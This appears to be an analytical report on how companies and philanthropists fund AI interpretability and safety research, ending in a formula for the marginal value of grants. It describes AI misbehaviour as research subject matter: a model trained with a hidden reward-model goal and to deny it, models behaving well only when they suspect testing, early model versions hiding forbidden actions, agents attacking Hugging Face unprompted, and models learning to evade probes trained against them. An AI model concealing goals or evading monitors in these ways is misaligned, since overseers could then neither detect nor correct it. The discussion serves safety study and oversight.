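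In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Their sample covers the three companies that Delaney and colleagues studied, plus Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. Unlike the earlier count, it includes research on problems that arise after a product's release, such as misinformation.

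The universities contributed 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383. The study's table also lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers under "All Generative AI". These must exclude the safety papers, because the figures add up to 9,439 only if the safety papers are added to them. On that reading, safety makes up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

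The two studies also assign papers to companies differently. If a paper's first author worked at Anthropic and its other three authors worked at Stanford, Delaney and colleagues would count it as one company paper. For much of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues would credit Anthropic with a quarter of the paper and Stanford with the rest. If the affiliations were reversed, Delaney and colleagues would leave the paper out unless Anthropic put it on its website, while Strauss and colleagues would credit Anthropic with three-quarters of it. Some of the difference between the two sets of numbers therefore comes from how the studies count papers rather than how much research companies do.

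The two counts are also not fully independent, because Strauss and colleagues took some of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from the earlier study. They searched for papers mainly by terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which could miss interpretability research on images or proteins.

Strauss and colleagues also describe the subjects companies avoid. Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed products, such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, invented facts and errors in code.

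This fits poorly with the simplest version of the easy-alignment argument, which implies that companies should have been working hard on invented facts and coding errors, because customers notice them. Companies may have done this work but kept the results from competitors and from anyone who might sue. Strauss and colleagues point to signs that companies were keeping more of their findings internal and bringing research teams closer to product teams.

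If companies are less likely to publish research with clear commercial value, a count of papers will underrepresent it. When there are few papers on a subject, grant-makers can't tell from the count alone whether companies don't care about it or care enough to keep their work private. But they can be fairly confident that unpublished research won't help outside safety researchers.

These counts are also out of date. The first ended before Goodfire announced any investment, and the second ended a year and a half before the summer of OpenAI's breaches. Research teams' own plans are a better guide to what companies are doing now, although developers rarely publish how many people or how much money they devote to interpretability.

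### What the companies' teams are working on

In 2025, after its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reconsidered how it chose projects. In December it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe.

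The team's approach is to pick such a problem, find a task on existing models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest method first, which may be a prompt, a probe or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers turn to more complicated tools only if the simple ones fall short. They can still explore something out of curiosity, but should limit the time they spend before testing whether it is useful.

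Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 helped inspire this approach. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only for that reason. Researchers found directions in its activations related to this awareness, suppressed them, and checked whether the model behaved worse. They could do this without knowing how the model computed anything else.

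Starting with simple methods may produce tools that companies can use. But the team chooses its problems for their importance to safety, and few customers would pay to find out whether a model behaves differently during tests, so the change of direction is not a sign that interpretability at Google DeepMind has become a commercial project. But one of the largest groups in the field is now putting less effort into fully understanding models, which could leave more of that work to universities, Goodfire and Anthropic.

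Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, because customers constantly use Claude in situations that nobody trained it for. If interpretability could explain why training carries over to some situations and not others, Anthropic could make a better product.

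The overlap is only partial. Customers will tell Anthropic if training fails to carry over from customer service to legal work, but not if it fails to carry over to a situation in which the model could escape human control, since that situation may not arise until much later. Research on the first failure might help with the second, but only if both have similar causes.

OpenAI's interpretability work has been less steady. In 2023 its Superalignment team, set up to work on controlling much more capable AI, used GPT-4 to write explanations of what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 responded to. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, left for Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues wrote a few months later that it was unclear whether such work would continue.

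Other researchers at OpenAI continued to work on interpretability. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues published a method for training small models in which most connections are zero, so that people can trace the few that matter for a given task. This is basic research, because these models are far less efficient to train and run than ordinary ones and OpenAI couldn't sell them. In 2026 the company added probes to its internal monitoring and brought in Goodfire.

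Within three years, OpenAI started a prominent safety team, dissolved it, continued some interpretability research elsewhere in the company, and considered spending $5 billion on a vendor. A philanthropist who decided in 2023 to leave research on automated neuron explanations to OpenAI would have had to reconsider within a year.

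## Whether commercial research covers what safety needs

OpenAI's changes of direction would matter less if other companies reliably did the work that safety depends on. If alignment is hard, people will need to find goals that a model hides, check what developers say about their models, share tools and models for research, and learn much more about how networks compute. Companies worked on all of this in 2025 and 2026, but the share that outsiders could use varied widely.

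### Hidden goals

Anthropic did the best-known work on hidden goals, though the work had no obvious customer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the trial in which teams searched a model for a planted fault. The researchers first trained a version of Claude on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught Claude to satisfy some of these preferences. It then began to satisfy others it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general goal of satisfying reward models' preferences. The researchers also trained it not to admit this goal.

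Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. One successful method used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model behaved oddly. Researchers then searched for training text that activated the same features and found the invented documents.

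The trial is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the fourth team had neither. A goal that comes from a set of documents is also unusually easy to trace. If ordinary training gave a model a bad goal, there might be no document that mentions it.

In a later, much larger test, *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that had another model write varied prompts and then read the answers. As in tests of steering, simple methods were hard to beat. Anthropic has continued to plant faults in models, as Delaney and colleagues thought it might.

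Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess models before release, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test. In April 2026, the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview examined rare episodes in which early versions of the model did something they seemed to know was forbidden and then tried to hide it. Features associated with concealment and manipulation were active during these episodes, even when the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

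This is close to what a hard-alignment world would require, and Anthropic paid for it. But the researchers studied episodes they already knew about, which is easier than finding a goal that has never affected the model's behaviour. Feature names are also guesses. A "concealment" feature might be active because the model is hiding something or because it is assessing whether someone else is.

Nobody knows how often these methods miss a real hidden goal, and that number matters a great deal to a decision about release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal. If an assessment would find such a goal 60% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to

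0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

If the assessment would find the goal 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. This assumes that the assessment never raises a false alarm. Researchers can estimate detection rates like the 60% or 95% only from planted goals, and real ones may be harder to find.

Apollo Research, a non-profit at the time, built the deception probe that law firms had no reason to pay for. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty in Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on harder cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversation, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still judged it too weak to serve as a robust defence.

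Some work on hidden faults does have commercial value. In August 2025 Goodfire published a method by Aranguri and McGrath for finding rare behaviours that a round of training has introduced. A model gives every possible next token a score, which it converts into a probability. The method compares a model's scores before and after the training and exaggerates the change:

s = s(after) + α × (s(after) − s(before))

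If training raised the chance of a dangerous next word from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tester would need about 1,000 tries to see it. With α = 2, the chance would rise to about 9%, and the tester would need about 11 tries. Any developer would want to find such a fault before its customers do. The method is less useful for a fault that appears only in response to a trigger, such as the year 2024, unless the tester happens to include the trigger in the prompt.

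### The dispute over intentional design

A tool that finds faults in a model can also help remove them through training, and Goodfire wants to sell that service. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), by Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath, compares ordinary training to guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, change something and try again. The "intentional design" it proposes would let them see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

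McGrath's illustration is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but it also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire starts with the gradient g, which describes how a small change in the activations would affect the training objective. It then scores each sparse autoencoder feature by

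average over tokens of z × (f · g)

where f is the feature's direction and z is how active the feature is. High scores for pirate features show that the example is teaching pirate talk. The developer can then try to keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. Eventually a language model with a written set of principles might make this choice for every example.

Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work. McGrath explains that training still favors pirate talk, so the model learns another way to represent it. He says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the training teaches.

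Critics worry that the same thing will happen with deception. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online essay from the same month, classes Goodfire's plan as what safety researchers call "the Most Forbidden Technique". A developer detects bad thoughts in a model's reasoning or activations and penalises them. The model then learns to have the same thoughts where the detector misses them, so the tool stops working as a check. The essay grants that choosing among parts of a gradient is different from penalising thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid the problem. Some commenters thought it wasn't, because the pressure would move to the parts of the model that nobody understands.

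A hypothetical example shows why this would be hard to notice. Suppose a model tells 100 lies in 10,000 answers, and a probe catches 90 of them. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe flags only 9 lies in the same number of answers. The model may now tell only 10 lies, with the probe still catching 90% of them, which would mean the training worked very well. But the probe would also flag 9 if the model still told 90 lies and had learned to lie in ways that the probe catches only 10% of the time, which would mean the training achieved almost nothing.

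McGrath accepts that simple versions of the idea fail like this, but says versions with fairly small changes have held up so far. In Goodfire's work on invented claims, the probes that supplied the rewards ran on an unchanged copy of the model, and a probe could still detect invented claims in the model after training. McGrath argues that ruling out the whole approach early could mean missing good solutions.

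That is reasonable evidence about invented claims, because a web search could show how many were left. A developer training against deception would have no such check, so it couldn't tell the model with 10 lies from the one with 90. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about deception, the case that worries safety researchers most.

McGrath also addresses a second objection, that training a model with interpretability techniques leaves them of little use for testing it. Amodei had proposed reserving interpretability for testing finished models. McGrath suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another, which would help if the two sets make different mistakes. Two probes that read nearly the same direction, for example, could fail together. A developer under pressure to improve its model would also be tempted to train with the tools it had reserved for testing, so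 there is good reason for someone outside the company to hold them.

One participant in the discussion of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* thought there was probably a general theory of when training on interpretability is good and when it is terrible. They expected it to come from thinking about the design of AI systems as a whole, and to look quite different from Goodfire's research. Such a theory would be extremely useful to safety researchers but hard to sell.

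How much the dispute matters depends on who uses the method. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, an online thread, a critic noted that McGrath had said he didn't see Goodfire's techniques going into the training of the most advanced models. The critic gave this some weight but couldn't see how the company would become profitable otherwise. Since November, Goodfire has had an agreement to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Monitoring a run is much less risky than training on the results, but an engineer who sees a problem on the monitor will want to fix it. If the engineer keeps changing the data until the monitor looks normal, the process selects to some degree for models that look normal on the monitor, even though no probe supplied a reward.

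### OpenAI's embedded assessments

After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The agreements that followed in November cover four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
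| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitors again | Versions of the model from during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and old transcripts |
| Goodfire | Monitor, debug and align training runs | Model internals |

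Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task centres on model internals. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. That could do a lot of good, because a fault that Goodfire spots halfway through training might never reach the public. But people outside OpenAI need to know whether they can trust the company's claims, and they will see only what Goodfire publishes as the work goes on. Apollo has made a firmer commitment. Mowshowitz quotes its promise that both its reports will set out methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess.

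Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce is a non-profit and will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, which must first approve each staff member. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

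OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from Transluce's report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public if one of them turned out to be deceptive. However, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee.

Apollo also can't publish anything an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that assessors contacted by an employee who isn't on an approved list have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help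 assessors find their blind spots, and she objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The access may be too narrow even for the assessors' own questions. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had set out to learn whether models subvert oversight during training, testing and internal use. If it can examine only part of one training run, a clean result will provide very little evidence about the rest. Apollo did secure the right to explain such limits in public, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency"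 and treats as an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI's protocols for publication and conflicts of interest include disclosure periods before assessors publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors make them public. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model is deceptive, because customers might keep using the model during the delay.

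The protocols on conflicts cover disclosure and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually stops people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that they don't assess a future employer too leniently. Goodfire's conflict is larger, because OpenAI considered buying the whole company. At the reported price of over $5 billion, a researcher who owned 0.1% of Goodfire would have received about $5 million. Goodfire turned the offer down, which is reassuring, but OpenAI or another developer could make a new one.

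Goodfire also has a conflict of interest in the other direction, since Anthropic owns part of it and could benefit from a finding that embarrasses OpenAI. This doesn't mean that Goodfire's researchers will bias their results. The conflicts matter less for debugging, where OpenAI can check whether a fix works, than they would for a public verdict on whether a model is safe. If Goodfire issued such verdicts, someone without a stake in the outcome would need to check its work.

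OpenAI gave these organisations access voluntarily, and three of the four will investigate questions that matter a great deal if alignment is hard. But the developer still chooses the assessors, approves their staff and decides what they can see. Demand for audits on these terms will produce few with findings that are bad for the developer.

### Open tools and models

Researchers without access to OpenAI can still study models that anyone can download. Companies supplied most of the models worth studying and some of the best tools. In May 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing how a model's features influence one another as it produces an answer, along with examples on small open models. Two weeks later Goodfire published a replication of the method on a simple known mechanism. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of sparse autoencoders and related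 tools for its Gemma 3 models.

Companies have commercial reasons to share such tools, but the tools also reach people no company would pay, such as a student who wants to show that a popular tool doesn't work.

The gap is in scale. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, an earlier open model from the developer of Kimi K3, has about a trillion. Even at one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte of memory, so a researcher would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to load the model, before storing any activations or training any tools. Anyone can download such a model, but few university groups can afford to experiment on it. The most capable closed models can't be downloaded at all, and researchers who work only on open models will miss any fault that appears only in the closed ones.

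A hosted service can solve the problem of scale, but the company that runs it decides what researchers can see. Before releasing Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content and malicious behaviour so that customers couldn't turn them up. Safety researchers could apply for access, and Goodfire decided each case. This was a sensible precaution, but researchers studying malicious behaviour need those features. A hosted service can also close. If Ember is absorbed into Silico, researchers may no longer have the original tool to repeat old experiments, whereas anyone who downloaded Gemma Scope 2 can keep it.

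### Basic science and the people who do it

Companies also produced a good deal of basic science. Goodfire's 2025 publications include work on splitting a model's weights into simpler parts and a study of how a reasoning model works internally. Goodfire also joined researchers from other organisations in surveying research on circuits, the chains of features that produce an answer. This is more than one would expect from Arrow's argument that companies can't keep the benefits of basic research.

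Goodfire needs this work for intentional design, and it lists several problems it would have to solve first. Models often store concepts along curves, which sparse autoencoders describe poorly. The meaning of a model's parts can drift during training, so a tool that worked at the start can give wrong readings by the end. Few people have studied how to interpret gradients. Safety researchers need to solve the same problems. For example, a deception probe that became inaccurate during training would be dangerous if developers kept trusting it.

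Commercial research covers what safety needs only up to the point where a company would stop. McGrath likes intentional design partly because it makes progress measurable, since researchers can check whether their tools make training produce the results they want and improve the tools until they do. By this standard, research that gives developers more control over models counts for much more than research that works out when a tool fails or finds a fault that nobody yet knows how to train away. A method that works on most of the behaviours customers care about is good enough for a product, but in a safety case about a model that might be deceptive, the problem is the behaviours on which the method fails.

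Some of Goodfire's basic research started at a non-profit, Apollo Research. By May 2024, Apollo's interpretability team had published three papers and was beginning to develop tests for deception that use a model's internals (Apollo Research, 2024). Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on two of those papers, and Sharkey both went to Goodfire, where Bushnaq was first author of its June 2025 paper on splitting up weights. Apollo now lists science, monitoring and governance as its areas of work on its website and invites visitors to try a product called Watcher.

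Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, which invested in Goodfire, call the company "the center of gravity for interpretability" and say it has drawn people from DeepMind, OpenAI, Stanford, Harvard and Apollo. This is a strength for investors, but concentrating so much talent in one company also concentrates the choice of what the field studies. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public mission against profit. But its leaders have to keep investors and customers happy, which Apollo's interpretability team didn't have to do in 2024.

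Sharkey and Bushnaq continued their basic research at Goodfire, so the greater loss may be in work that only an independent group would do, such as testing a vendor's tools on deceptive models and publishing the failures. People who move to a company also learn things they can't share. A Goodfire researcher inside OpenAI can watch a training run that no academic will see, and could learn which methods fail on the largest models. The rest of the field will benefit only from what is published.

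Even openly published research can be hard for outsiders to follow. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* says that researchers had explained some of the field's high-priority directions only in the "related work" sections of papers, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. To help fix this, Goodfire gave three lectures in a Stanford course on interpretability in autumn 2025 and put the recordings online. It also started a fellowship programme for interpretability researchers. Together with the prospect of well-paid jobs, these efforts could bring more people into the field than Goodfire hires away from non-profits.

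Suppose a company hires six researchers from non-profits and has them spend half their time on products. Safety research loses the equivalent of three full-time researchers. If the company's fellowships and salaries also attract 20 newcomers, and a quarter of them end up doing useful safety research, the field gains five, more than it lost. If only a tenth do, it gains two, fewer than it lost. Nobody has published figures that would show which share is closer to the truth. The loss also comes before any gain, because the six leave at once while the newcomers need a year or two of supervision. The people best able to supervise them are often the ones the companies have just hired.

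## What an additional grant is worth

Philanthropists can fund safety work that companies leave out, but a donor must also consider what other philanthropists will fund, because their budgets have grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (helping people enter the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, more than the combined total of all five venture capital rounds for interpretability start-ups.

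### What funders pay for

Much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to other kinds of safety research. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new non-profit that works on alignment through mathematical theory and experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three.

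Interpretability was more prominent in a 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, which expected to spend roughly $40 million on it in five months. *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the call's 21 research areas, requires anyone who uses interpretability for a practical task to compare it with the best methods that don't look inside the model.

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, also wants tools that beat such methods. In 2026 it offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for research on detecting deception in language models or steering models away from it. The call excludes AI for science and work on making models reason more accurately, both of which companies have good reason to fund. Schmidt Sciences doesn't give commercial interest as its reason for excluding them, and it also excludes general-purpose auditing tools, which are harder to sell.

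Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a contest between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Such a contest could show how often interpretability tools miss a hidden fault, a figure that vendors have little reason to publish.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, or about £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects if they used all of it. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund, so companies already pay for some research that a government body helps to choose. On interpretability, the project asked whether lie detectors that work on current models will work on more capable ones, and whether they become less effective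 when developers train models against them.

Governments can change their plans as easily as companies can. In February 2026 UK AISI said that applications for another round of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, would open that summer. According to the fund's website, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

In June 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, a programme of university research on interpretability, control and resistance to attacks. NSF gave no budget in its announcement. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), says industry underfunds the chosen problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff".

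That is only partly convincing. DARPA's five interpretability challenges include automating explanations, tracing why an AI agent took a series of actions, and judging scientific results that surpass human expertise. Goodfire already sells an agent that runs interpretability experiments, and after July OpenAI had a strong reason to find out why its agents acted as they did. Eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that agreed on the challenges, and they would presumably welcome outside funding to solve some of their problems.

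DARPA says it wants AI Forge to complement commercial research and create ways for companies to invest later. If AI Forge succeeds, companies will eventually take over some of the work. Even then, the grants would have been unnecessary only if the companies would have done the same work just as soon without them.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests several other ways for the US government to support interpretability, without proposing an amount. Tax credits for companies would be the easiest to waste. If a company already spends $10 million a year on interpretability, a 20% credit costs the government $2 million and adds no research unless the company does more than it already planned. The Federation also wants agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy it, but concedes that nobody has a good way to rank models by interpretability. It suggests the government could be a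 "buyer of first resort" for interpretability platforms. Sharkey and Bushnaq, who are thanked in the proposal for their help, both went to work for Goodfire, which sells such a platform.

### How Open Philanthropy ranked the research

Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers when it drew up its 21 areas. It marked its favourites with a star, and areas where a proposal would have to be unusually good with a dagger. This is one funder's ranking from 2025, not a survey of the field, but the funder was backing it with money.

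The funder starred three kinds of work as favourites: using knowledge of a model's internals to accomplish something practical, control evaluations, which test whether a model could get away with sabotaging its developer if it tried, and research on models with deliberately planted faults. It did not star activation monitoring, finding better ways to represent features, or studying very small "toy" models. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect research on planted faults, so the funder favoured at least one kind of work that companies seemed unlikely to pay for.

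The ranking also shows how quickly such judgments go out of date. Open Philanthropy wrote that, as far as it knew, probes hadn't yet proved useful for realistic oversight. By January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both deployed them. A funder who backed a basic misuse probe in 2025 might have paid for work that companies were about to do anyway.

### A formula for marginal value

A funder can combine these considerations in a formula. The marginal value of a grant is the sum, over possible worlds, of

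P × (B − A) × (1 − r).

P is the probability of the world. B is the expected safety benefit of the work in that world, allowing for the chance that the project fails. A is the harm the work does by speeding up the development of more capable AI, and r is the replacement rate. The factor 1 − r applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because work that would have happened anyway would have done the same harm.

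Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects that each cost $1 million. One builds debugging tools and the other looks for ways to detect hidden goals. The figures below are invented. In this example, the easy and hard worlds are equally likely and neither project speeds up capabilities, so A = 0.

| Project | World | P | B | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging tools | Easy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
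| Debugging tools | Hard | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Detecting hidden goals | Easy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Detecting hidden goals | Hard | 0.5 | 10 | 0.4 | 3 |

The debugging tools score 0.25 in total, and detecting hidden goals scores 3.025, less than 1% of which comes from the easy world. The replacement rates differ only slightly between worlds because companies get much the same customer complaints in both.

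Now suppose that the work also makes AI more capable, and that this does harm only in the hard world. If A is 3 for debugging tools, their score becomes

0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (2 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.05,

so the grant does slightly more harm than good. If A is 1 for detecting hidden goals, that project still scores 2.725.

An A of 3 may be too pessimistic, since it is hard to find a major advance in capabilities that depended on interpretability. But A is probably above zero. One of the starred projects on Open Philanthropy's list was to find and remove the parts of a model's weights that are only noise, which could improve the model's performance. The project was meant to measure what a model can do before it becomes dangerous, but a company could use the same method to improve its product. With the other figures unchanged, debugging tools do net harm only if A is above 2.5.

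### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, with A back at zero, gives these scores:

| Assumption | Debugging tools | Detecting hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.25 | 3.025 |
| The easy world is 90% likely | 0.13 | 0.645 |
| Companies would do 90% of the hidden-goal work in the hard world | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| Companies would do no debugging work | 1.5 | 3.025 |
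| In the hard world, the hidden-goal work has a benefit of 0.5, not 10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Changing P or r does not easily reverse the order. A grant for debugging tools would be worth more than one for detecting hidden goals only if the easy world were more than 99% likely, or if companies did more than 95% of the hidden-goal work in the hard world. Even if companies did no debugging, a grant for it would be worth only half as much as one for detecting hidden goals.

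The result depends far more on B, especially the guess that detecting hidden goals is worth 10 in a hard world. That value could represent a 10% chance of a benefit of 100. If the chance were below 0.75%, debugging tools would be the better choice. A funder would therefore probably learn more from estimating the research's chance of success than from spending months estimating how much companies will do.

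B should also include only the benefit over the next best method. In *AuditBench*, prompting tools beat interpretability tools at finding planted faults. If prompting could already provide 8 of the 10 units, interpretability would add only 2, and the project's score would fall from 3.025 to 0.625. Funders therefore have good reason to insist on comparisons with methods that don't look inside a model. But basic research may lose such comparisons for years before it produces anything useful.

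The values of p and r matter more when the alternative is outside AI. Coefficient Giving also funds biosecurity, and had committed more than $150 million to it in 2026 by the time it published its figures. Suppose $1 million spent on preventing pandemics scores 1.5, regardless of how hard alignment is. Detecting hidden goals then scores lower if the hard world is less than about 24% likely, or if companies would do more than about 70% of the work there.

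### Evidence from 2026 on the probability of a hard world

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to, which counts against the idea that ordinary training is enough to make AI safe. But OpenAI's existing monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have flagged the attack if it had been running. If making AI safe were hard, we would expect at least some dangerous faults to be much better hidden than this one.

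Suppose a funder thinks an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by now in a hard world and a 30% chance in an easy one. If the two worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the hard world rises to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67%.

The score for detecting hidden goals then rises from about 3 to about 4. This is a substantial change, but reasonable disagreements about B affect the score much more.

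Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview is more direct evidence of hidden faults, but it is weaker because the researchers already knew about the episodes they examined. Jack Lindsey's December remark that alignment training often generalises poorly also slightly favours the hard world, because poor generalisation makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

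Schmidt Sciences says that language models now commonly mislead users, even on simple tasks. Since customers can notice many of these cases, these cases are better evidence that current training is imperfect than that models have hidden goals.

Resolution argues that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to make anyone confident that things will go well before a company trains a superintelligent model. There was an obvious incentive to argue this, because Resolution was announcing an organisation that would try to do better. The claim could also be true in an easy world, where things would go well but nobody could know that in advance. It is therefore a better reason to do research that would settle the question than to assign a high probability to a hard world.

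None of this justifies a precise figure. But two funders who give the hard world probabilities of 20% and 80% would still agree on which of these projects to fund, even though they would disagree about how much to spend on AI safety. At 20%, detecting hidden goals scores 1.24 and debugging tools score 0.16. At 80%, the scores are 4.81 and 0.34.

### Estimating replacement

Nobody can observe r, because it depends on what would have happened without the grant, and companies' publications don't settle it either.

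Funders could learn more by following up the proposals they reject, as GiveWell did with mosquito nets. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, leaving about 40 unfunded. If 10 of those 40 went ahead within a year with other money, that would suggest a replacement rate of about 25%. The rate for the winners would probably be higher, because other funders are most likely to want the best proposals, but the estimate would still be better than a guess and would cost very little.

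Other philanthropists can also replace a donor's grant. Resolution expects an "enormous influx" of money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If it arrives, the best projects in 2028 may get funded without a given donor's help, which is a reason to give sooner. Coefficient Giving also argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

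Suppose a company is certain to do the hidden-goal work, but two years later than a grant would. The grant matters only if the dangerous model arrives during those two years. If there is a 20% chance of that, the effective replacement rate is 80%, and the project is worth about 1 in the hard world instead of 3. A funder who expected the model to arrive much later would value the project at close to zero, even with the same beliefs about alignment and the company.

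*When you donate can matter more than where* (Manifund, 2026) claims a 53-fold return on early funding for the research organisation Timaeus. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, including money from individuals who make grants on Manifund's behalf with budgets it gives them. It later merged with Resolution. Crediting Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant gives $32 million, which Manifund treats as the return on that $600,000.

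That figure measures only money raised, and Resolution still has to turn the $160 million into useful research. The one-fifth share is a guess. Other funders also helped, including Open Philanthropy, whose list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, shows about $1.6 million to Timaeus. Timaeus is also one of Manifund's biggest successes, and Manifund was raising money when it made the calculation.

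### When a grant attracts company money

A small grant can add to the interpretability work that companies do. In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Bloom used his grant to release SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and to work with Google DeepMind on the first Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia began as a game and became open interpretability software that both DeepMind and Anthropic use.

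If a grant leads companies to do extra safety work, r can be negative. For example, a grant that pays for 10 experiments and prompts a company to do another 3 has an r of −0.3, so the formula multiplies its value by 1.3. This overstates the grant's value if the company's researchers would otherwise have done other useful safety work, and the funder should then subtract the value of that work. Companies may also use the tools to improve their products, which would raise A.

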